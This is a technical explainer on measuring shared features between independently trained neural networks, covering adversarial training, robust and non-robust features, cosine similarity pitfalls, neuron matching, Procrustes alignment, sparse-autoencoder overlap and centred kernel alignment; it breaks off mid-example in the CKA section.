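# Cosine similarity between independently trained networks as a measure of shared features in robust and standard models

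## Representations, features and adversarial training

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Machine-learning researchers use it and related methods to compare neural networks. They give the same picture to two networks that were trained separately on the same task, then check how similar the resulting vectors are. In such comparisons, robust image classifiers, which are trained to withstand small changes to a picture meant to fool them, appear to resemble one another more than ordinary classifiers do. Some researchers conclude that robust classifiers learn a common set of features. Judging that claim requires understanding what a network computes on the way to its answer and what robust training changes.

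### From a picture to a predicted class

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, includes photographs of cats that are 32 pixels high and 32 wide. With three colour values per pixel, such a photograph enters a network as 3,072 numbers. The network is a chain of layers, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write as

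$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

where $f^{(1)}$ is the first layer and $f^{(L)}$ the last. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is a new list of numbers, the activations of that layer's neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives mostly right answers on the training pictures.

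The penultimate layer matters most here. Its activations for a photograph $x$ form a vector $R(x)$, the representation of $x$. In ResNet-50, a widely used architecture, this vector has 2,048 entries. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that the rest of the network is only a linear classifier acting on $R(x)$. For each class, the last layer multiplies the entries by that class's weights and adds up the products, plus a constant. The ten sums are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these numbers as probabilities and take the class with the largest as the prediction. If "cat" has a logit of 6.1 and "dog" has 4.0, softmax gives "cat" about eight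 times the probability of "dog", and the network predicts "cat" unless another class scores higher.

Logits are easy to compare across networks because the "cat" logit means the same thing in each. Hidden neurons have no such labels, so neuron 17 in one network may be unrelated to neuron 17 in another. Klabunde and colleagues note that two networks can produce similar outputs from dissimilar representations, so similar outputs do not establish that the networks learned the same features.

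In this report, a feature is a function that takes an input and returns one number measuring how strongly some pattern is present. A single neuron computes a feature, and so does any weighted sum of neurons in a layer, which corresponds to a direction in the space of representations. Early evidence suggested that single neurons are no more fundamental as features than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most excited individual neurons with those that scored highest along random directions, and found the two sets equally coherent. Some neurons are also clearly mixtures themselves, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

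### Why it matters whether networks share features

Two networks count as independently trained when neither used anything from the other's training. They may differ only in their random initial weights, with the same architecture and training images. Researchers can also vary the architecture or give each network a separate set of images. Szegedy and colleagues did all of these, including training networks on two disjoint halves of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with 30,000 images in each.

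Whether networks share features matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks reach their answers. Understanding what a single neuron does can take a great deal of work, and the explanation carries over to other networks only if they contain the same feature. Otherwise, researchers have to start again with each new model. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the term universality for the hypothesis that analogous features, and analogous connections between them, form across models and tasks. If the strongest version is true, they wrote, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

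Olah and colleagues had little evidence for universality and described it as anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). These are low-level features, and it remained unclear whether higher-level ones behave the same way. They also warned that different features can correlate highly, which matters for every method of comparison. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, still calls the degree of universality a basic open question.

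### Adversarial examples

Some of the first signs that separately trained networks have something in common came from their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a class of their choosing. They found such a change for every picture they tried. In one set, AlexNet labelled a variety of altered pictures "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong.

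Networks that were not used to generate these adversarial examples also misclassified many of them. On MNIST, digits altered to cause errors in a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each produced a 20.3% error rate in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, whereas larger random noise produced no errors. The rate varied considerably between pairs of networks and was only 2% for some.

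Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason why such tiny changes work, along with a quick way to find them. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. Shift every input by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. No single input has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and pictures have thousands. For a whole network the same recipe uses the gradient of the loss $L$, the measure of error that training reduces:

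$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit picture can record, this changed the answer of the classifier GoogLeNet on a photograph of a panda. The new answer was "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

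The size of a perturbation $\delta$ depends on how one measures it, and two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it allows every value to change, but only slightly. The same $\varepsilon$ allows different changes under the two norms, so a robustness level is hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the image size. On a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by half its range if the others stay fixed, or all 3,072 values to change by about 0.009 each. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, or about 0.031 per value. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.7.

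### Training against the worst case

Standard training minimizes the average loss on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

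The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximization attacks the current network by finding, for each picture, the perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method takes several small steps that raise the loss and moves the picture back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps. The outer minimization is then an ordinary training update on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The attack has to run again at every update because the most damaging perturbations change as the weights change.

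Earlier versions of adversarial training used the one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at large $\varepsilon$, networks trained this way had no resistance to attacks of several steps. Their own CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack with an L-infinity limit of 8. This robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, 87.3% compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after standard training. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, since networks called "robust" still fail often under attack. The term also applies only to a stated kind and size of perturbation.

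### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks that do well on ordinary pictures are easy to fool because they have learned real patterns in the data. On their account, these patterns predict the label well, but people do not notice them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Another explanation treats the weakness as a flaw caused by too little data or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

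They made this precise for a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is a function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled so that over the data it has mean 0 and variance 1. It is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, or a robust feature for short, if the correlation stays above some $\gamma > 0$ when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

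$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum is the lowest value that any of them can produce. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. In a deep network, the features are the activations of the penultimate layer.

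A linear feature shows how robust and non-robust features differ. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$, and limit the perturbation to an L2 norm of $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation is parallel to $w$ and lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. When $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a feature with usefulness 0.8 and $\|w\|_2 = 1$ keeps a correlation of 0.3 with the label. If $\|w\|_2 = 4$ instead, the correlation falls to −1.2, and the feature points to the wrong class on average. Because every feature has variance 1, features with large weights are those that amplify a faint pattern. Faint patterns can predict the label as well as strong ones, and the standard training objective does not favor either.

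### Training on mislabelled pictures

To show that real data contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as they could manage, only those features indicated the right answer. They first trained a standard ResNet-50. For each training picture, they chose a new target class, altered the picture within a small L2 limit (0.5 on CIFAR-10) until the network assigned it to that class, and labelled the altered picture with that class. To a person, the labels look wrong, such as "deer" on a picture of a cat. They then trained a new network on this set alone, in the standard way, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

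They chose the target class in two ways. In one version, they picked it at random, so that visible content gave almost no information about the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule that shifted every class to the next one on the list, so that a network relying on visible content would learn to call cats deer and misclassify the test images. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes.

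| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The fixed-rule row is stronger evidence, because in the random version a little robust information could leak into the labels through the perturbations. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage yields a small amount of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, the robust features point away from the correct answer, yet the new networks still got 43.7% and 64.4% right.

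Goh (2019), *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also points out that the definition is looser than the intuition behind it. The second test uses a feature's "robust usefulness". A feature made by adding a useful robust feature to a fragile, useless one can fail this test while still predicting the label, so it counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that networks trained on the relabelled pictures could not have done well on the test set if all their non-robust features were of this kind. This seems right, since a useless component carries no information about new pictures.

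The experiment does not show that every adversarial example comes from non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that it does. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Adversarial examples that do come from non-robust features should transfer between networks, because independently trained networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features from the same data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures, and those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This suggests that standard networks already share some of their features.

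### From fewer features to the same features

Adversarial training directly affects which of these features a network uses. If the network puts weight on a non-robust feature, the inner maximization can perturb the input so that the feature points away from the correct label. This raises the loss, so the outer minimization reduces the weight. Engstrom and colleagues therefore describe robustness as a prior on features, a restriction that the trainer imposes in advance on what the network may learn.

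Adversarial training reduces the number of features a network can use, so robust models may learn the same ones, and their representations of a given picture should then be more alike than those of standard models. Suppose that a task offers 100 equally useful features and that each network learns ten of them at random. Two networks will then share one feature on average. If adversarial training rules out 80 of the 100, two robust networks that each learn ten of the remaining 20 will share five on average. Real networks do not learn features at random, but the reasoning has the same form. The modified universality hypothesis, the strongest version of this argument, extends it to robust models of any architecture.

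## Cosine similarity of feature vectors from two networks

For two vectors $u$ and $v$ with $d$ entries each, such as two networks' representations of the same photograph, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two feature vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it, so a difference in the overall scale of the two networks' activations has no effect. Researchers compare two networks by averaging the cosine similarity over many images.

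Cosine similarity can compare representations from the same network directly, because entry 5, for example, always comes from the same neuron. When the representations come from two networks, the formula multiplies the activations of neurons that may be unrelated.

### Neurons without fixed places

Suppose two small networks each have three neurons in the penultimate layer, and a photograph produces the representation (3, 1, 0) in network A and (0, 3, 1) in network B. The dot product is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 and both vectors have length √10, so the cosine is 0.3. But if B is just A with its neurons in a different order, so that B's second, third and first neurons correspond to A's first, second and third, then reordering B's neurons to match A's changes its vector to (3, 1, 0) and raises the cosine to 1.

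Swapping two neurons in any hidden layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. The random initial weights largely determine which neuron ends up in which role, so two independently trained networks are unlikely to have their neurons in the same order. The layers may also differ in width. ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer and ResNet-50 has 2,048, and the dot product is undefined for vectors of different lengths. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to equalize the widths. One pads the shorter vectors with zeros, and the other uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Neither method identifies which neurons correspond to each other.

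Each logit corresponds to the same class in both networks, so researchers can take the cosine of two logit vectors without aligning them first. Aligning them would make the comparison worse. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores the order of coordinates would treat a network that confidently predicts "cat" as equivalent to one that confidently predicts "dog".

A single picture can't show that networks A and B have the same neurons in a different order, because their vectors could contain the same values even if the neurons don't correspond. To show that B's second neuron plays the same role as A's first, their activations have to rise and fall together over many pictures. Researchers therefore stack the representations of $m$ pictures into a matrix $X$ for one network and $Y$ for the other, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron. The cosine between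 a column of $X$ and a column of $Y$ is meaningful as long as both networks received the same pictures in the same order, whereas comparing rows makes sense only if the neurons correspond.

### What unrelated vectors score

To interpret a cosine of 0.3, we need to know the typical cosine between unrelated vectors. Suppose the entries of two vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Scaled to length 1, the second vector points in a random direction, and the cosine is its component along the first. The squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.044 for 512 neurons and 0.022 for 2,048. Even a cosine of 0.2 would be strong evidence that two vectors of these sizes are related.

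Chance cosines between real representations can vary more widely. If nearly all the variation in both layers lies along the same 20 directions, the relevant dimension is closer to 20 than to 512, and their standard deviation is about 0.22.

A bigger departure comes from activations that cannot be negative. Most image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero. A rectified standard normal variable has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square 1/2. For two independent vectors of such values, the dot product is about $d/2\pi$ and the product of the lengths about $d/2$, so the cosine is about

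$$\frac{d/2\pi}{d/2}=\frac{1}{\pi}\approx 0.32.$$

Two networks with nothing in common would thus score about as high as A and B did before their neurons were reordered. For entries that all have the same mean and variance, the chance cosine is $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. A ResNet's penultimate layer averages each channel over several positions in the picture, which makes $c$ smaller and raises the chance cosine. With 16 positions that varied independently, it would be 0.88. Positions in a real picture do not vary independently, and sparse activations also lower the cosine, so it is safer to measure the chance level than to assume it, for example by pairing network A's vector for each picture with network B's vector for a different picture.

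Mean-centring removes most of this offset by subtracting each neuron's average activation over all the pictures, so that the vector describes how a picture's activations differ from the average. For example, suppose a picture produces (10, 12) in one network and (12, 10) in the other, and every neuron averages 11. The raw cosine is 240/244, or about 0.98, but only because all four neurons are usually active. After centring, the vectors are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine is −1.

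A few large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, interpret the cosine as a sum of contributions, one from each coordinate of the normalized vectors. Suppose that 511 of 512 coordinates are unrelated noise of size 1 and the remaining one is 50 in both networks. The cosine is then about 2,500/3,011, or 0.83, and a single neuron accounts for all of it. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation prevents this. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did something similar before predicting one network's activations from another's, because the most active channels would otherwise have dominated the fit. However, this scaling also gives more weight to neurons that barely vary, some of which may carry only noise.

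### Rescaling neurons without changing the answers

How large a coordinate is can be an accident of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for recommender systems, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film, and predict the user's interest from the dot product. Let the rows of $P$ be the user vectors and the rows of $B$ the item vectors. For any diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal,

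$$(PD)(BD^{-1})^\top = P\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = PB^\top .$$

Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by a constant, and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by that constant, leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first coordinate moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

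The regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, determines whether training leaves this freedom open. If the penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, every choice of $D$ is equally good. Steck and colleagues give an extreme case, a model with as many dimensions as items, in which one permissible $D$ makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, as weight decay roughly does in deep learning, only rotations remain free. Rotations do not change cosines, so the cosines are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, they rescaled the same trained model in three reasonable ways and got very different item similarities each time.

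Their proofs cover only linear models and compare vectors within one model. They expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers are regularized differently. Part of the argument carries over exactly, since ReLU networks can also be rescaled without changing their output, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in a footnote to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Multiplying the weights and the constant feeding a neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input. Doing this to the second neuron of network A changes the representation (3, 1, 0) to (3, 10, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.58, even though the original and rescaled networks compute the same function and their neurons are in the same order.

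Two networks trained by the same recipe probably end up with similar values for these scales, because training does not set them at random. A robust network and a standard one are trained differently, so their scales are less likely to be similar. Some of the distance between the two networks could come from differences in scale alone.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. If training holds every vector at length 1, the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely, because a rescaling would generally change some of their lengths. Contrastive methods such as CLIP and SimCLR normalize their vectors before computing the loss. Normalizing after training does not help, because by then the arbitrary scales have altered the directions. This seems right, but it does not apply to ordinary classifiers, whose last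 layer takes plain dot products with representations of any length. Bouhsine also lists deep networks trained with weight decay, dropout and batch normalization among the cases where the warning holds.

### Matching neurons one to one

The oldest remedy for the coordinate problem is to find each neuron's counterpart. Li and colleagues trained four networks of the AlexNet type on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from four different random initializations. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation over the ImageNet validation pictures, which is the cosine between two mean-centred columns:

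$$r_{ij}=\cos\big(X_{\cdot i}-\bar X_{\cdot i},\; Y_{\cdot j}-\bar Y_{\cdot j}\big).$$

Because the correlation ignores the scale of each neuron, the rescaling of a ReLU network has no effect on it.

They then paired the neurons in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each neuron with the one it correlates with most in the other network, so several neurons can share a partner. Matching gives every neuron a different partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations. The two methods agreed for most neurons in the first layer. Where they differed, the correlation with the one-to-one partner was often much weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons for faces where the other uses five, which leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

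Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but many neurons had no counterpart. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons had no one-to-one match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The use of correlation as the measure does not seem to explain the missing matches. When Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also detects non-linear dependence, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

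A feature may still be present in both networks when a neuron in one has no single matching neuron in the other. Li and colleagues also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. A good prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of neurons in the two networks span similar subspaces, but that the individual neurons represent different directions within them. This evidence comes from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons that Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand. The experiment is therefore least informative about the layers closest to the penultimate one.

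### Rotating one network onto the other

Reordering neurons is too strict a way to align networks that share subspaces but divide them differently. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur and another for wheels, while a second network has one neuron for their sum and another for their difference. Both layers hold the same information, but no neuron in one closely matches a neuron in the other. Rotating the coordinates turns one pair into the other.

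Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the best such rotation. Let $X$ and $Y$ be mean-centred matrices of the same size. The method finds the orthogonal matrix $Q$, a rotation that may include a reflection, which brings $YQ$ closest to $X$:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Since a rotation does not change the size of $Y$, minimizing the distance amounts to maximizing the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $X$ and $YQ$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X=USV^\top$, which writes the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The best choice is $Q=UV^\top$, and the maximum is the sum of the stretches in $S$, known as the nuclear norm $\|Y^\top X\|_*$.

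Williams and colleagues use the same rotation to define an angle $\theta$ between the two representations:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}.$$

This measure is the cosine similarity between two whole matrices, each treated as one long vector, after the best rotation. Unlike an average of the cosines for individual images, it gives more weight to images with longer feature vectors. The Procrustes distance $d$ and the angle $\theta$ obey the law of cosines, $d^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F\cos\theta$. If both matrices have Frobenius norm 1, $d^2$ is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) uses this relation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives a version of the Procrustes distance for layers of unequal width.

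Rotating a network's picture vectors preserves all distances and angles between them, so Procrustes alignment compares the shapes of two clouds of points and ignores how the information is divided among neurons. A looser comparison allows any invertible linear map. Klabunde and colleagues recount the argument that this is reasonable because the next layer could undo such a map. The objections are that training does not treat such representations alike and that, with more neurons than pictures, almost any two representations become equivalent.

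| Alignment | Two layers count as the same if | Differences that still lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | each neuron has the same activations as its namesake, up to one common scale | any change in the order of the neurons |
| Reordering | the neurons are the same under other names | mixing neurons, or rescaling them separately |
| Rotation | the pictures lie at the same relative distances and angles | rescaling neurons separately |
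| Any invertible linear map | weighted sums of one layer's neurons reproduce the other's | few, and none with more neurons than pictures |

The right row of the table depends on the purpose. A rotation loses nothing if features are directions, but if single neurons matter, perhaps because the ReLU acts on each one separately, a rotation can give a perfect score to layers that have no neurons in common. Centred kernel alignment compares the similarities between pictures inside each network, so it doesn't require searching for a map.

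### How a flexible alignment inflates the score

Alignment picks the best of many possible maps, so the vectors will match partly by chance. With a single image, if the features are not centred, some rotation will always point one network's vector in the same direction as the other's, so the cosine after alignment is always 1. More images constrain the rotation, but it still has a lot of freedom, with 130,816 adjustable parameters in 512 dimensions.

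Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, worked out how bad this gets. They constructed networks with no relation to each other and derived the error of the usual estimate when the number of pictures $m$ is much larger than the number of neurons $n$. Restated as a cosine, their result is that unrelated representations score about

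$$\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\approx 0.85\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} .$$

For 512 neurons and the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, the formula gives 0.19, although the true similarity is 0. The formula no longer applies with only 50 pictures, but a separate calculation for random Gaussian activations gives about 0.98. Halving the error takes four times as many pictures. Williams and colleagues saw the same effect in real networks. When they compared convolutional layers and treated every position as a separate neuron, the measured distance was still growing after they had used all 10,000 pictures.

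Reordering neurons is less flexible, but choosing the best match for each neuron still raises the measured similarity. Over 100 pictures, the best of 512 unrelated neurons will correlate at about 0.3 with a given neuron, and over 10,000 pictures at about 0.03. Randomly initialized networks may match more closely than this. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports some match similarity between two networks before any training, and attributes it to initial weights drawn from the same distribution.

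A simple safeguard against this inflation is to fit the alignment on some of the pictures and compute the cosine on the rest. Pospisil and colleagues also offer an estimator that lets the user reduce systematic error by accepting more random error. The inflation matters most when researchers compare groups of networks. If robust networks concentrate their activations in fewer directions than standard ones, the alignment can inflate the cosine by a different amount in each group, and a gap between the two scores may partly reflect that difference.

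### When the coordinates are shared from the start

Two sets of vectors from the same network need no rotation, as when researchers train several sparse autoencoders on one language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions in a layer's activation space and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a small share of them. Each dictionary feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes. Entry 5 of every decoder vector refers to the same neuron. The standard training recipe also keeps decoder vectors at length 1, so they can't be rescaled. Two SAEs can then differ in the order of their features, which matching resolves, and in the features themselves.

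Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order for both and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with both cosines at least 0.7. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an accidental match at that level is practically impossible. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds, about 35% of a Pythia SAE's features still appeared in no other run, and many of these were easy to interpret.

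Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. In their experiments, larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features lowered the overlap between SAEs, while longer training raised it. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation overlapped more than newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

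Later work has partly confirmed and partly reinterpreted this finding. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Low overlap can therefore result from too little training data, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens.

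Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, how often another run contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. This is much higher than 42%, but the dictionary was half the size, the model was different, and the criterion ignored the encoder. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count and a strict one for this reason. Across the 96 GPT-2 SAEs, about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable group shrank only to around 8%, levelling off at 10 billion tokens. The stable group collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stability reflects something the language model has learned.

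The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or to predicting the next token. Their decoder vectors were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the subspace found with one seed fitted the unstable features of other seeds well. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often find different axes within the same subspace, much as Li and colleagues had suggested for neurons. They showed that this can happen in an artificial dataset with 100 true features. SAEs recovered the 80 that pointed in general directions almost every time, but the 20 that lay in a common plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the unstable features still spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, against 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises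 this way.

Two features that closely match in direction also may not do the same thing. Karl Li (2026) tested this in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. He removed one SAE's feature from the model's activations, separately removed the matching feature of an SAE trained with another seed, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. He counted the pair as equivalent if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when he shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

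The same comparison at the layer where the features sit gives an error of

$$1+r^2-2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations over all image positions, and $r$ the ratio of the sizes of those activations. Checking whether this error was at most 0.25 predicted the result at the output correctly for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer. When $c$ is 0.7, the error cannot fall below $1-0.7^2=0.51$, even if both features are active in exactly the same places. A pair that barely meets the usual criterion for a shared feature is therefore well outside this tolerance.

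## Comparing the geometry of two networks with centred kernel alignment

We can compare two networks without matching up their neurons if we compare how each network relates the same pictures to one another. Suppose network A represents two photographs of cats with similar vectors and a photograph of a truck with a very different one. We can check whether the same holds in network B by measuring lengths and angles among B's own vectors. Neuroscientists were already comparing brain areas and species this way when *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks. CKA has since become the most common tool for this comparison.

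### A cosine between two tables

As before, let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be two networks' representations of the same $m$ pictures, with each neuron's mean subtracted. Within each network, take the dot product between every pair of pictures:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top .$$

Both tables have $m$ rows and $m$ columns, even if one network has 512 neurons and the other 2,048. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of $m^2$ numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

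$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

The numerator cannot be negative for tables of this kind, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose network A represents three pictures as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and network B has the same three points turned by 90 degrees, at (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). For each picture, the cosine between A's vector and B's is 0. Yet the dot products within each network are the same:

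$$K=L=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&-2\\-2&2&0\\-2&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

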